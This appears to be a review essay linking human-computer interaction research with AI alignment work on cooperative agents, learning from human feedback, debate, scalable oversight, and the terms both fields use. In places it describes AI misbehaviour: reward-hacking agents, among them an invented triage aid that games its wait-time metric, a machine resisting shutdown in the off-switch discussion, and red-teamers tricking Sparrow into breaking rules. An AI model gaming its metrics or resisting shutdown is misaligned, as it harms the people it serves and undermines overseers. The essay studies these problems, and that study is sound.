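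Then 60 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk played all five kitchens, each person with only one kind of agent. Teams with the human-model agent scored higher than teams with either other agent in three kitchens, and about the same as the better of those teams in the remaining two. Across all five kitchens, the human-model agent's lead was statistically significant over the self-play agent (p = .01) and the population agent (p < .01), though smaller than in simulation.

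Carroll and colleagues thought that the gap had narrowed because people adapt. In the cramped kitchen, the self-play agent kept to one route to the serving counter even when a human stood in the way, and people learned to keep clear. In the ring, it kept colliding with its partner until the human gave way. The agent's score therefore depended partly on the human's effort to work around it. An HCI researcher would probably have measured that effort or asked the participants about it, but Carroll and colleagues measured only the team's score.

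The experimenters also removed 41 games from the analysis. In some, the player did nothing or stopped early. In many others, people ignored the cooking and got in the agent's way, perhaps because they knew it was an AI and wanted to see what would break it. With these games included, the lead over self-play fell just short of significance (p = .06), while the lead over the population agent remained significant. Excluding them is reasonable for measuring how well willing partners do with the agent, but anyone planning to release such an agent to the public would also want to know what happens when people try to break it.

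Carroll and colleagues wrote that human-robot interaction "has already embraced our main point" that designers shouldn't assume an optimal human. They added a demonstration for deep reinforcement learning, with an open game in which others could repeat it. They also mentioned a rival explanation that they thought unlikely, which was that practising with an erratic imitator might help simply because it exposes an agent to more situations, whether or not the imitator resembles a person.

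### DeepMind's partners without human data

Two years later, a DeepMind team produced good evidence for something close to that rival explanation. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, trained a cooking partner without recording any human games for it. They called the method Fictitious Co-Play:

1. Train 32 agents separately by self-play from different random starting points, so that they pick up different habits, such as which way to walk round the ring.
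2. Keep three versions of each agent: untrained, half as good as it eventually became, and fully trained.
3. Freeze all 96, and train a new agent to score as well as it can with every one of them.

The frozen partners cannot adapt, so the new agent has to. Including the weaker versions in training was essential. The new agent and a program that imitated human players together delivered an average of 10.6 soups per game, but only 4.7 when the agent had trained without the weaker versions. With an untrained partner that behaved more or less at random, leaving out the weaker versions reduced the average from 8.6 to 1.0.

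The human study improved on Berkeley's by having each participant play with agents from every training method and by asking, after every two games, which partner they had preferred. The 114 participants, recruited through the website Prolific, each played 20 one-minute games and earned 10 cents for each soup. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered more soups than teams with the self-play, population or human-model agents (p < 0.001 in each case). Participants also preferred it to all three, though only narrowly to the human-model agent (p = 0.047).

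When asked, people also clearly preferred the human-model agent to the population agent (p = 0.003), although teams with either agent delivered about the same number of soups. Their comments suggest why one partner might be more annoying than another with a similar score. One participant noticed that some partners moved around them while others got "stuck" until the participant stepped aside. The Fictitious Co-Play agent used the two pots about equally, as people do, whereas the other agents strongly favoured one.

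This revised Carroll and colleagues' conclusion that agents need to learn from human play. But the comparison put the human-model agent at somewhat of a disadvantage. Strouse and colleagues recorded only five human games per kitchen and used half the data for the agent's practice partner, while the Berkeley team had started with two or three times as many games. The result shows that varied artificial partners can replace a small amount of human data, but it is weaker evidence of how an agent trained with more human data would perform. Strouse and colleagues suggested combining the two methods.

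Both cooking studies also left out the agent's uncertainty about what the human wants, which had made the Berkeley theory relevant to alignment. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, only the human knows what counts as success, whereas in Overcooked the designers write a reward function that both players share. The agent has to predict its partner's moves but doesn't have to learn its partner's goals. Strouse and colleagues acknowledged that their method needs "a known and fixed reward function" and warned that it does not guarantee that an agent will respect its partner's preferences or welfare. They suggested adding data on human preferences, which alignment researchers were already using to train other systems.

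### Warmth and competence

Kevin McKee, who helped to lead the DeepMind cooking study, then examined people's preferences more closely with two psychologists in *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation* (McKee, Bai and Fiske, 2022). They drew on research showing that people quickly judge a stranger's competence, meaning how well the stranger can achieve their aims, and the stranger's warmth. They expressed warmth as a question: "How aligned are this actor's goals and interests with one's own?" An alignment researcher could ask the same question about an AI system, although warmth in this study is only people's impression.

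The researchers used a game called Coins because, unlike Overcooked, it gives players a reason to be selfish. Two players move around a small room collecting coins, each of which matches one player's colour. A player gains one point for picking up any coin, but if it is the other player's colour, the other player loses two points. Both do best if each sticks to their own colour. The researchers trained two kinds of agent, one selfish and one that also valued its partner's score. They also made a clumsy version of each by overriding half its moves, which gave them four agents.

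| Study | Participants | What they did | How preferences were measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 12 one-minute games, meeting all four agents | Stated after every two games |
| 2 | 99 | The same, with two points added to every outcome so that nobody could lose points | Stated after every two games |
| 3 | 301 | One game with one agent, then another | Choice to play again with that agent or alone |

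After each game with an agent, participants rated how warm, well-intentioned, competent and intelligent it seemed. They rated the considerate agents as much warmer than the selfish ones, so at least in this simple game their impressions matched the agents' behavior. They also rated the steady agents as more competent than the clumsy ones.

In all three studies, participants' impressions of the agents predicted their preferences better than their own scores did. In the first, impressions accounted for about 44% of the variation in stated preferences and scores for about 36%. In the third, where participants chose a real partner for a paid game, the corresponding measure of fit was 0.24 for impressions and 0.10 for scores. Each extra point of perceived warmth roughly doubled the odds that a participant would choose to play with the agent again (odds ratio 2.10). The odds ratios for stated preference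 in the first two studies were similar, at 2.23 and 2.63.

In the first two studies, people liked an agent slightly less the more competent it seemed, and in the third, competence made no measurable difference. McKee and colleagues hadn't expected this and did not settle on an explanation. The reason may be that a selfish partner does more damage when it plays well. Participants did prefer the clumsy selfish agent to the steady one.

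Participants' comments were surprisingly emotional for a one-minute game about coins. One wrote, "I felt anger and hatred towards this green character." Another felt bad about exploiting a gentle partner and wrote, "I stole some of their coins because it was easy." These reactions would be familiar to HCI researchers. The paper appeared at a conference on multi-agent systems, but it cites a related CHI 2021 study of how perceived warmth and competence affect people's choice of an AI system.

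McKee and colleagues suggested that developers could eventually train agents to be preferred by people, but warned in a footnote that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. An agent might learn to seem warm without becoming more considerate. They also wrote that measuring preferences "does not solve the fundamental problem of value alignment". More modestly, they recommended that researchers who build cooperative agents routinely ask people what they think of the agents.

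### The Cooperative AI agenda

McKee had also co-written *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), a broader plan for research of this kind, prepared for a NeurIPS workshop that year. Allan Dafoe worked on AI governance at the Future of Humanity Institute, and his seven co-authors were at DeepMind. They wanted AI researchers to study how people, machines and organisations can find ways to improve their joint welfare, and thought too much research was on games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. In their citation analysis, such games accounted for roughly 10–15% of the multi-agent work cited by machine learning papers, compared with 2% for economics papers.

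The agenda covers four abilities that cooperation may require: understanding others, communicating with them, making commitments that others can rely on, and building institutions such as norms and laws. In its simplest example, which is about understanding, two researchers each choose between topic C and topic D. The first is happy with either, so long as they work together, while the second prefers C. The first gets 1 point if their choices match, loses 0.1 by choosing C alone, and gets 0 by choosing D alone, so she should choose C only if she is at least 52% sure that her colleague will. If she underestimates her colleague's liking for C, she'll choose D and both will do worse, although they had no conflict of interest.

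Dafoe and colleagues grouped human-machine interaction with AI alignment, which few other documents of the period did. They called both "vertical" problems, because one person is in charge and the machine should do what that person intends, as when an email assistant answers messages for its owner. "Horizontal" problems arise between two or more parties whose wishes all count, as when two people's assistants negotiate with each other. In their agenda, Dafoe and colleagues focus mainly on horizontal problems. They take everyone's preferences as given, and treat a person with a perfectly aligned machine as a special case in which no conflict remains.

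By grouping HCI with alignment, Dafoe and colleagues acknowledged that the two fields had a subject in common, but they set both aside. They said that both fields concentrate on control and give too little attention to bargaining, credible communication, trust and commitment. The charge about trust is hard to accept for HCI, given the literature that the Partnership on AI had reviewed a year earlier.

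The agenda draws on research about users. In discussing machines that work with people, it cites the design researcher Donald Norman on users' preferences and expectations, and a 2013 paper on legible motion, which Dragan had studied before she began working on alignment. It also mentions self-driving cars that handled other self-driving cars well but struggled with assertive human drivers who inch forward at junctions. These are short references in a document mostly about game theory and multi-agent systems, and its authors said their review of earlier work had "a heavy bias towards multi-agent research".

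### What later experiments changed

*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) used the cooking game again to address the weakness that Strouse and colleagues had admitted. In its version, cooks can use onions or tomatoes, and a human player might dislike onions and pick up only tomatoes. An agent trained by Fictitious Co-Play ignored this and added onions, producing mixed soups that were worth nothing. Its practice partners had varied in skill and habits, but all had wanted to make the same soup. The paper added practice partners with different preferences, including some that lower the score. This brought back some of the uncertainty about what people want that the Berkeley theory had started with.

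*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) set a stricter standard than beating older agents by comparing four agents with an expert human partner in the ring-shaped kitchen. Only the paper's own agent, CoMeDi, did better with 25 users than the expert had (p = 0.045). The sample was small and the margin narrow, so the result needs to be replicated before anyone calls CoMeDi better than a human partner.

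Some later researchers ran their experiments without recruiting people. *BCR-DRL* (2024) describes Overcooked as a standardised benchmark and uses Berkeley's imitation players as the human side in three of the kitchens. This is cheap and easy to repeat, but it leaves out one of the more interesting findings of the original user study, that real people learned to work around an inflexible agent while the imitators couldn't.

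*On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* (2024) changed the game's screen to show the human player a forecast of the agent's next few moves, drawn as a trail of arrows and fading icons. Most earlier work had tried to make the agent better at predicting the person, but this display was meant to help the person predict the agent, as Dragan's work on robot motion had done a decade before. The game was still in use in 2025, when participants in the experiment for *CooT* played with seven different agents in each of three kitchens.

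The ideas in these papers moved mostly from human-centered fields into AI research. Dragan brought models of imperfect humans from human-robot interaction into alignment theory and deep reinforcement learning, and DeepMind's researchers added methods from psychology and a reference to CHI. The papers don't show whether HCI researchers took up the cooking game in turn. The off-switch game gave them an obvious way to contribute, since it includes a parameter for human error that someone would have to measure.

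## Research on human feedback and human judgement

In the cooking experiments, the machine started with a goal and had to learn how its partner would behave. Other researchers built machines that learn the goal itself from people's reactions, such as a key press, a choice between two video clips or a verdict on an argument. Researchers close to HCI worked on this first, and alignment researchers took it up in 2017. They cited the earlier algorithms but made much less use of the earlier findings about the people giving feedback.

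### Training by approval

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, described a program that a person trains roughly as one trains a dog. The trainer watches it act and presses one key to approve or another to disapprove. They called the method TAMER, for "Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement". The program never sees the game's own score. It builds a model of the trainer, which predicts how much approval each possible action would get in the current situation, and then repeats four steps:

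1. Take the action with the highest predicted approval.
2. If the trainer presses a key, compare the reaction with the prediction.
3. Adjust the model to reduce the error.
4. If the trainer presses nothing, leave the model alone, because the trainer may have looked away or may be satisfied.

In TAMER, the trainer's approval takes the place of a reward, but Knox and Stone warned that it is "not an exact replacement" for one. An ordinary reward describes one moment, and the program has to work out which earlier moves led to it. A trainer has already thought ahead, and might approve a move in Tetris because it leaves room for later pieces. TAMER therefore chooses the move with the highest predicted immediate approval and doesn't add up approval over the future.

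Human reaction times were a problem when the program acted quickly. In Tetris it made less than one move per second, so trainers could react to each. The other test was Mountain Car, in which a simulated car rocks back and forth between two hills until it has the momentum to reach the top. There the program acted about every 150 milliseconds, too fast for anyone to judge single actions. Knox and Stone assumed, based on psychological data on response times, that a key press referred to something between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds earlier, with every moment in that span equally likely. If the press came just as an action in Mountain Car ended, that action got no credit, the one before it got 25%, and the two before that got 37.5% each.

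Nine people trained programs to play Tetris and nineteen trained programs to control a car. At least a quarter of each group could not program. The Tetris programs were clearing about 66 lines per game by the third game, when the best method without a trainer in the paper's main comparison was clearing 5. An earlier version of that method had reached about 42, but its developers rejected it because it had lost the skill by the fifth game. Some methods without a trainer eventually did far better than the human-trained programs, and one cleared 586,103 lines per game after 3,000 games. Human training therefore led to faster early progress but not the best final play. Results with the car depended a good deal on the trainer. Programs with the five best trainers consistently beat the conventional learning programs, while those with the five worst did somewhat worse than the stronger of the conventional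 programs. A technical background made no obvious difference, since the four car trainers without one did at least as well as the other fifteen.

Knox and Stone took some care over their participants for a paper about an algorithm. They gave the trainers practice runs and published the instructions the trainers received. But they told every trainer to aim for the highest game score, so the study shows that people can teach a goal they were given, not how well they would teach one of their own. Knox and Stone also suspected, but had not tested, that trainers raise their standards as the program improves, so that the same move earns less approval later.

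### How people teach

Five years later, Knox co-wrote *Power to the People* (Amershi, Cakmak et al., 2014), a review of "interactive machine learning", in which a user corrects a system in small steps and immediately sees the effect of each correction. The term had reached HCI in 2003 with Crayons, a program that learned to separate an object from its background while the user painted over parts of the picture. Amershi and colleagues argued that designers of such systems had to study the users, and they collected cases in which people had not behaved as the algorithms assumed.

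Thomaz and Breazeal noticed that volunteers teaching a simulated robot to bake a cake gave more praise than blame, and Knox and Stone later confirmed this bias. It can stop a program from finishing its task. Suppose a trainer gives a simulated frog one point for every step towards the water and takes away half a point for every step back. A frog programmed to maximise its total future points can pace back and forth forever, gaining half a point per round trip, because reaching the water ends the lesson and the points. This gave researchers a reason to prefer programs like TAMER, which use only immediate approval. After several rounds of user studies, Knox and Stone also designed a program that could take long-term approval into account and still reach the goal.

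Some of the cake-baking volunteers also used feedback to tell the robot what to do next, although the experimenters had told them that they could not. They were supposed to click on an object only to show that their approval concerned it, but some praised an empty bowl that the robot was about to have a chance to pick up. Thomaz and Breazeal changed the program to treat such clicks as advice, and it learned significantly better.

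People also disliked answering too many questions. In "active learning", a program picks the examples it is least sure about and asks a person, called an "oracle", to label them. When Cakmak and colleagues had people teach a robot this way, participants found the constant questions annoying, and some said they had started to "turn their brain off". Robots that asked only some of the time learned just as fast. Between two such robots, people preferred the one that asked questions only when invited.

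The information people saw while labeling data also affected their accuracy. Rosenthal and Dey asked people to label emails and recordings of activities, and varied the supporting information. The labels were most accurate when people saw enough context and the system's prediction, but not how uncertain the system was.

Amershi and colleagues chose cases to illustrate the user's role and did not claim to survey the field, so their article can't show how common each problem was. They ended by proposing that machine learning and HCI researchers collaborate. Machine learning researchers tended to write algorithms that tolerate errors in people's answers, while HCI researchers tended to design interactions that reduce those errors, and the two approaches could be combined. They also asked for a common language, because several fields were working on the same process under different names. The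 article appeared in AI Magazine, which printed Russell and colleagues' research priorities for safe AI the following year.

### Choosing between two clips

Alignment researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind also trained agents from human feedback. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to train agents for tasks whose goals nobody could write down as a reward function, and they presented this as a step towards agents that pursue people's actual objectives. Modern agents needed hundreds or thousands of hours of practice, far more than a person could supervise by pressing keys. The researchers therefore trained a second program, the reward predictor, on a small number of human judgements and used it to supply the rewards.

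Three processes ran side by side:

1. The agent acted in a game or simulation and learned to maximise the reward that the predictor gave it.
2. The system cut the agent's behaviour into clips of one to two seconds and showed a person two at a time. The person chose the left or the right clip, or answered "tie" or "can't tell".
3. The predictor was adjusted to fit all the choices so far, apart from the "can't tell" answers.

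To learn from a choice, the predictor has to turn its scores into a probability. Let R(A) be the sum of the predicted rewards over clip A, and R(B) the same for clip B. The probability that a person prefers A is then

P(A preferred) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B)).

Suppose the predictor gives clip A a total of 2 and clip B a total of 1. It then predicts that the person will choose A with probability 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73%. The penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's actual choice. If the person chooses A, the penalty is 0.31, and if the person chooses B, it is 1.31, so a surprising answer changes the predictor more. Only the difference between the totals matters, so totals of 102 and 101 would also give 73%.

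Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used the same curve for human error in the off-switch game. It implies that people hardly ever make a mistake when one option is much better. Christiano and colleagues thought this unrealistic, because people sometimes make mistakes no matter how easy the question is, so they assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time.

| Difference between the two totals | Chance of choosing the better clip, by the formula | With 10% random answers |
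|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 71% |
| 3 | 95% | 91% |
| 10 | More than 99.9% | 95% |

The paper assumes the 10% figure and does not report how often people actually made mistakes. It also treats mistakes as random. Random errors tend to cancel out over many answers, but a habit that most people share, such as the generosity of Thomaz and Breazeal's volunteers, does not. Four years later, *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for methods of this type, still used the formula without any information about people's systematic biases. It acknowledged that this could lead to poor conclusions about what people prefer and left the problem to future work.

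### How much feedback it took

People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. For simulated robots that had to walk, swim or balance, training on 700 comparisons worked nearly as well as training on the true reward. The team also collected 5,500 comparisons for each of seven Atari games, with mixed results. On most games, human answers worked about as well as, or slightly worse than, the same number of answers computed from the true score. In Qbert, the agent trained on human answers never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing.

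Human answers sometimes trained an agent better than the game's score did. In Enduro, a driving game, an agent learning from the score rarely overtook another car by chance, so it had little to learn from. The human labellers rewarded any progress towards overtaking, and the agent trained on their answers did better. The cake-baking volunteers had also used feedback to show the way to a goal when they praised the bowl.

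The best-known demonstration was a one-legged simulated robot that learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time. It is good evidence that people can teach something they would struggle to demonstrate or define in code. It is weaker evidence about ordinary users, because the researchers themselves gave the feedback for the backflip and the other new behaviours. For the standard tasks, the team also reported single runs with human feedback but averaged several runs with artificial feedback.

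Contractors gave most of the feedback on the standard tasks, and the paper's appendix prints their instructions. They were told to pick the clip in which "better things happen", and the researchers told them what counted as better. For the one-legged robot, moving right came first and height was the tiebreaker. For Atari games, contractors first played for five minutes. So the "human preferences" in the title were mostly the researchers' goals, which the contractors could recognise in a video. This was sensible for testing an algorithm against a known score, but it left open what would happen when labellers disagreed about the goal.

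### What the 2017 paper took from earlier work

Christiano and colleagues cited three of Knox's works, including the 2009 paper, and noted that TAMER also learned a reward function from people, though in much simpler settings. One of the three, from a conference on intelligent user interfaces, describes the program that Knox and Stone designed in response to people's generosity. They also cited a CHI paper on Picbreeder, a website where visitors breed pictures by choosing the ones they like. They cited neither "Power to the People" nor Thomaz and Breazeal's study of how people teach. They described their method as a special case of the Berkeley group's cooperative game, one where the human can only state preferences.

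The team reached several conclusions that researchers of interactive learning would have recognised. It used comparisons because people gave them more consistently than scores. Comparisons also avoid the problem of trainers who score too generously, since nobody can favour both clips at once. When the researchers collected all the feedback at the start, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it repeated the same rally endlessly. They concluded that people have to keep giving feedback while the agent learns. Amershi and colleagues had already made this case when they argued for quick, repeated correction.

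The researchers also did some informal interface testing. With very short clips, people needed a while just to understand what was going on. With longer clips, the time they took grew in proportion to the clip's length. The researchers chose the shortest length at which this held. An HCI researcher would have expanded this result into a study that reported the number of participants and measured their errors, but the paper describes it in a few sentences. The researchers thought the human answers may have fallen short because of mistakes, disagreement between contractors and uneven working hours, and suggested that a better process for outsourcing labels could fix some of this.

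They also used active learning, picking the pairs of clips for which the predictions of several versions of the predictor differed most. In some tasks this made the agent perform worse. They treated this as a problem of how to estimate uncertainty better, and did not consider whether those pairs were also harder or more tiring for people to judge.

AI safety researchers may have done little to study the people who labeled their data partly because buying more labels was easier. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) estimated that a day of computing for an Atari agent cost about $25, and that 5,000 labels took five hours of work, worth about $36 at the American minimum wage.

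The influence also went the other way. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), a survey that Stone co-wrote, listed the comparison method among the main ways for people to guide an agent and credited it with drastically reducing human effort. It called choosing which questions to ask an important research challenge. Because each side used the other's work, learning from human feedback was a real common subject, though the researchers mostly exchanged algorithms.

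### Why debate needs a good judge

Comparing clips works only if people can tell which clip is better. Some alignment researchers expected future systems to give answers that nobody could check unaided, and they proposed debate as one way to address this. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) explained the idea and asked for help with its weakest part, the human judge.

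In a debate, two AI systems defend different answers to a question, and a person decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The systems are trained only to win. In one example, one system recommends a holiday in Alaska and the other recommends Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes two weeks. The traveller might never have thought of passports, but can check how long the express service takes. The first system should have used its strongest objection, so even one short exchange gives some evidence about all the arguments the debaters left out.

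The hope behind debate is that telling the truth is the best way to win. This depends entirely on the judge, whose verdict is the systems' reward. Irving and Askell thought that debate would amplify the judge's tendencies, good or bad. A judge willing to correct a bias once an opponent points it out might reach better answers than they could alone, while one who enjoys hearing a prejudice confirmed would teach the systems to appeal to that prejudice. They suspected that debate works only when the judge is above some threshold of ability, and didn't know whether most people are.

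Voting can make judgement more or less accurate. With eleven independent judges, the majority is right about 75% of the time if each judge is right 60% of the time, but only about 25% of the time if each is right 40% of the time. The assumption of independence is doubtful, because a persuasive false argument may well mislead most of the judges at once.

### Experiments without machines

In 2019, AI systems were not good enough to hold a useful debate in ordinary language, so Irving and Askell proposed starting with people as the debaters. They credited the idea to HCI's Wizard of Oz method, but unlike in that method, their participants would know that no machine was involved. The experimenters would need questions with known answers that the judge didn't know, each with a false answer plausible enough to defend.

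They had tried two such games informally. In one, both debaters saw a photograph of a cat or a dog, and one of them lied about which it was. The judge saw only the rectangles the debaters drew on a blank image, and at the end each debater could reveal a single pixel. The honest player usually won by forcing the liar to disagree about smaller and smaller areas. But a judge could spoil the game by asking each player to name as many details as possible in fifteen seconds, because people are slow to invent lies, though an AI system might not be.

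In the other game, experts debated computer science in front of a layperson. In one session, the judge misunderstood the question and believed the expert who was lying. The honest expert didn't notice the misunderstanding because the judge had hardly spoken. In the next debate, the judge could ask questions throughout, and everyone who judged it picked the honest side. Irving and Askell did not present either session as data. Still, designs that hide one party's confusion from the other are a familiar problem in HCI, and Irving and Askell addressed it by changing how the judge and experts interacted.

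"AI Safety Needs Social Scientists" lists seven research questions that would also have suited HCI: how well untrained people judge debates, how to recognise good judges, whether skill in judging one subject carries over to others, whether training helps, which questions people answer reliably, which rules make a debate easier to judge, and whether teams do better than individuals.

But this work had a different purpose from most user research. Irving and Askell called it engineering because they wanted the best judgements people could give and were free to train judges or drop those who gave poor data. HCI researchers can rarely choose a product's users, and they usually treat a user's confusion as a reason to change the design.

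### Who answered the call

The article addressed social scientists, naming experimental and social psychology, cognitive science, economics and political science, with neuroscience and law as neighbouring fields. It did not list HCI, although the proposal's central method came from that field.

*AI safety needs social scientists* (2019), the OpenAI post that announced the article, described a workshop that several OpenAI researchers had helped to organise as a first step. It was held at Stanford University's Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences and led by the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and by Margaret Levi and Federica Carugati, who study political institutions. The group continued to meet regularly, and OpenAI said that it was hiring social scientists to work on these experiments full time. This went further than most of the earlier meetings, because it came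 with jobs and a list of experiments. Irving and Askell also thanked other social scientists, including Philip Tetlock, known for his research on forecasting, and the psychologist Tom Griffiths.

A direct reply from HCI researchers is hard to find, but some were already doing related work. Irving and Askell cited Cicero, a 2018 system in which online workers who disagreed about an answer discussed it and could change their minds. Daniel Weld, who helped write the Cicero paper, also worked on the beer-review study. The aid in that study that argued for the alternative answer resembled a debate with one speaker taking both sides. It did not measurably improve people's accuracy, a result that bears directly on whether hearing the other side helps a judge. HCI researchers were producing this evidence for their own reasons, not as part of the programme that OpenAI had announced.

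### Sparrow's rules and raters

Irving moved to DeepMind, where he was the last author of *Improving Alignment of Dialogue Agents via Targeted Human Judgements* (Glaese et al., 2022), which made the human judge's task easier. Glaese and colleagues trained a chatbot called Sparrow on human feedback. They thought that asking which reply was better was too vague, so they divided good behaviour into 23 rules, such as not making threats and not pretending to be human. In some conversations, participants chose between replies, as Christiano and colleagues' contractors had chosen between clips. In others, they tried to trick Sparrow into breaking a particular rule and then judged whether it had.

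Sparrow could also search the web and show a passage supporting a factual claim, so raters did not have to rely on their own knowledge. They judged its answers to factual questions plausible and supported by the evidence 78% of the time. When participants tried to make it break a rule, they succeeded in 8% of conversations, about a third as often as with the chatbot it was based on.

Both changes are interface design, though not labelled as such, and they follow the approach that Amershi and colleagues had associated with HCI, which is to reduce people's errors by asking better questions. But the results describe the chatbot's performance, not how carefully raters judged its answers. A rater who accepts an answer because a quoted passage looks authoritative adds to the 78% just as much as one who read the passage carefully. To tell the two apart, the researchers would have had to plant misleading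 passages and see which raters noticed.

### Hard questions and an unreliable assistant

Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic made the human overseer the focus of their experiment in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). They looked for tasks at which specialists succeed but ordinary people and the AI system both often fail. Ordinary participants then tried to get good answers from the system, and the experimenters used the specialists' knowledge to check the results. Irving and Askell had asked for much the same conditions in their debates.

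In an experiment by Bowman and colleagues, participants answered multiple-choice exam questions from many academic subjects, and questions about long texts that they didn't have time to read properly. They could discuss each question with a language model that was often wrong. With its help, they did substantially better than they did alone, and better than the model did alone. The researchers described simply chatting with a model as a trivial baseline for oversight, and the experiment as a proof of concept. It shows that people could correct a 2022 model's ordinary mistakes to some extent. A model trained to win arguments, or one trying to mislead people, would be a harder test.

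Language models can now conduct the debates that people had to act out in 2019, so researchers no longer have to wait for better machines to run that test. In 2025, Irving (by then at the UK's AI Security Institute) and colleagues published a sketch of how developers might use debate to argue that a system is safe. The sketch still depends on human judges whose errors are limited and well understood.

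Of these studies, Bowman and colleagues' is the closest to HCI practice. Like the beer-review experiment by Bansal and colleagues, it compares the person, the machine and the two together, and its main result is about people's decisions. In the 2017 study, by contrast, the contractors who compared clips were a source of labels, and the paper doesn't report how many there were. Bansal and colleagues went further than Bowman and colleagues by varying what participants saw, which let them separate the effect of the explanations from the effect of the advice.

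## Words both communities used and what each meant

Bowman and colleagues presented their 2022 experiment as research on oversight. Two years earlier, Bansal and colleagues had presented a similar one as research on team performance, so someone searching for one study by its terms could easily have missed the other. The communities also meant different things by some of the words they shared, including "safety", "control", "trust", "oversight", "feedback" and "alignment".

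### Safety

Shneiderman traced each quality in his phrase "reliable, safe and trustworthy" to a different source. Reliability comes from technical practices such as audit trails and benchmark tests. Safety comes from management, when leaders build a culture of safety by committing themselves to it, inviting staff to report problems, reviewing failures and near misses, and publishing reports of what went wrong. Trustworthiness comes from independent outsiders. He took much of this from established industries, and praised civil aviation's flight data recorders in particular.

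In this sense, safety depends largely on how an organisation behaves. For Amodei and colleagues, it depended on the machine's objective and training, and for Russell and colleagues, on the machine's incentives. A company with excellent incident reviews could still build a machine that resists being switched off, and people would then have lost control in the strict sense.

The two views differ most on whether people can recover from a failure. Shneiderman mentioned trading algorithms that lost billions of dollars within minutes, and noted that market managers with adequate logs can often repair the damage. A safety culture improves by learning from such events, so people must still be able to change the system after a failure. Alignment researchers worried about failures that would take that ability away. But their proposals also need an organisation where people report the first odd results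 and managers listen to them.

### Control

Shneiderman wanted designers to help people "steer, operate, and control their highly automated devices". A surgeon has this kind of control continuously, and a better instrument gives her more of it. Russell and colleagues used "control" in their research priorities to mean being able to repair a system its builders had got wrong.

In *Interactive AI Alignment* (2023), Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues treated two meanings of "control" as one problem. They noted that users of tools from medical assistants to music generators want more direct control over what a model does, and wrote that alignment researchers call this general problem the "control problem". They cited Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where the phrase refers to keeping a machine far more intelligent than its makers from acting against their wishes. A better set of sliders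 would help a composer get a sadder melody from a music generator, but it wouldn't help a laboratory that couldn't shut down such a machine.

The communities were closer on whether people should always have the final say. Shneiderman warned against excessive human control and approved of ignition locks that stop drunk drivers and systems that keep train drivers from speeding. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also thought a self-driving car shouldn't give a toddler an off switch. But designers set the limits in advance in Shneiderman's examples, while the robot in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' off-switch game works out for itself whether the person is reliable enough to obey, which gives the machine much more authority.

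### Trust and human oversight

For HCI researchers, trust is usually a person's attitude towards a system. Shneiderman preferred "trustworthy" because people sometimes trust systems that don't deserve it. Amodei and colleagues used "trusted policy" to mean a way of acting that engineers already consider safe. They proposed using such a policy to limit a learning agent to actions from which it could recover. Surveying users' trust would do little to show whether a policy is safe enough for that job.

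Human-centered AI and AI safety researchers used "oversight" for different people doing different work. Shneiderman's independent overseers include regulators, professional bodies that write standards, accounting firms that audit companies, and insurers that compensate people for failures. They examine how a company designs, operates and maintains its products. In scalable oversight, as Amodei and colleagues described it, the overseer is a person with limited time who judges the agent's behaviour. A company could have conscientious people judging its system's answers but no outside audit, and it could pass every audit even if those people approved answers they didn't understand.

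### Feedback and alignment

In interface design, feedback usually goes from the machine to the person. Donald Norman, in *The Design of Everyday Things*, used the word for information about what a user's action has done, such as the tone after a key press. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) describes feedback from a person to a robot, which learns when the person approves its action, corrects it or demonstrates a better one. The second kind depends on the first, because people can't sensibly approve an action if the machine hasn't shown them what it did.

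Terry and colleagues summarised the aim of alignment as an AI that "produces intended outcomes without undesirable side effects". That leaves open what the AI should be aligned with. They quoted the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who distinguished "instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, ideal preferences, interests and values". A smoker who asks a shopping assistant for cigarettes has given an instruction and revealed a preference, but he may wish he didn't want them, in which case the assistant can't satisfy everything on Gabriel's list.

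Outside alignment research, people used "aligned" more loosely to mean that two parties want the same thing, as in question 7 of the Partnership on AI's framework and McKee and colleagues' definition of warmth.

### An invented case: the triage aid

In this invented example, a hospital uses an AI aid to suggest which emergency patient a nurse should see next. The developers trained the aid to shorten the recorded wait, which runs from the patient's arrival until staff first log contact. The aid learns to recommend a thirty-second check of every new arrival, because the check counts as first contact and ends the recorded wait. The average recorded wait falls from 60 minutes to 15. But the checks take up so much of the nurses' time that the average wait for treatment rises from 90 minutes to 110.

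An alignment researcher would call this reward hacking. In Leike and colleagues' notation, R is the recorded wait and R\* is the time until treatment, weighted toward urgent patients. She would plot both during training, since a widening gap would show that the aid was getting better at the wrong task. Then she would change the reward function, either by counting the time until treatment or by learning a new reward from doctors' comparisons of pairs of shifts.

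An HCI researcher would probably start with the nurse, whose screen shows a satisfactory wait of 15 minutes for a patient who has waited an hour. He would call this a misleading display, or a case of overreliance if the nurse followed the suggestions without question. He would watch several shifts, time the real waits, and test how often nurses reject a bad suggestion. He might then add a second clock showing the time without treatment and an easy way to override the aid. Under Shneiderman's safety culture, there would also be a review whenever a patient got worse after a quick check, and the reviewers might then question the target itself.

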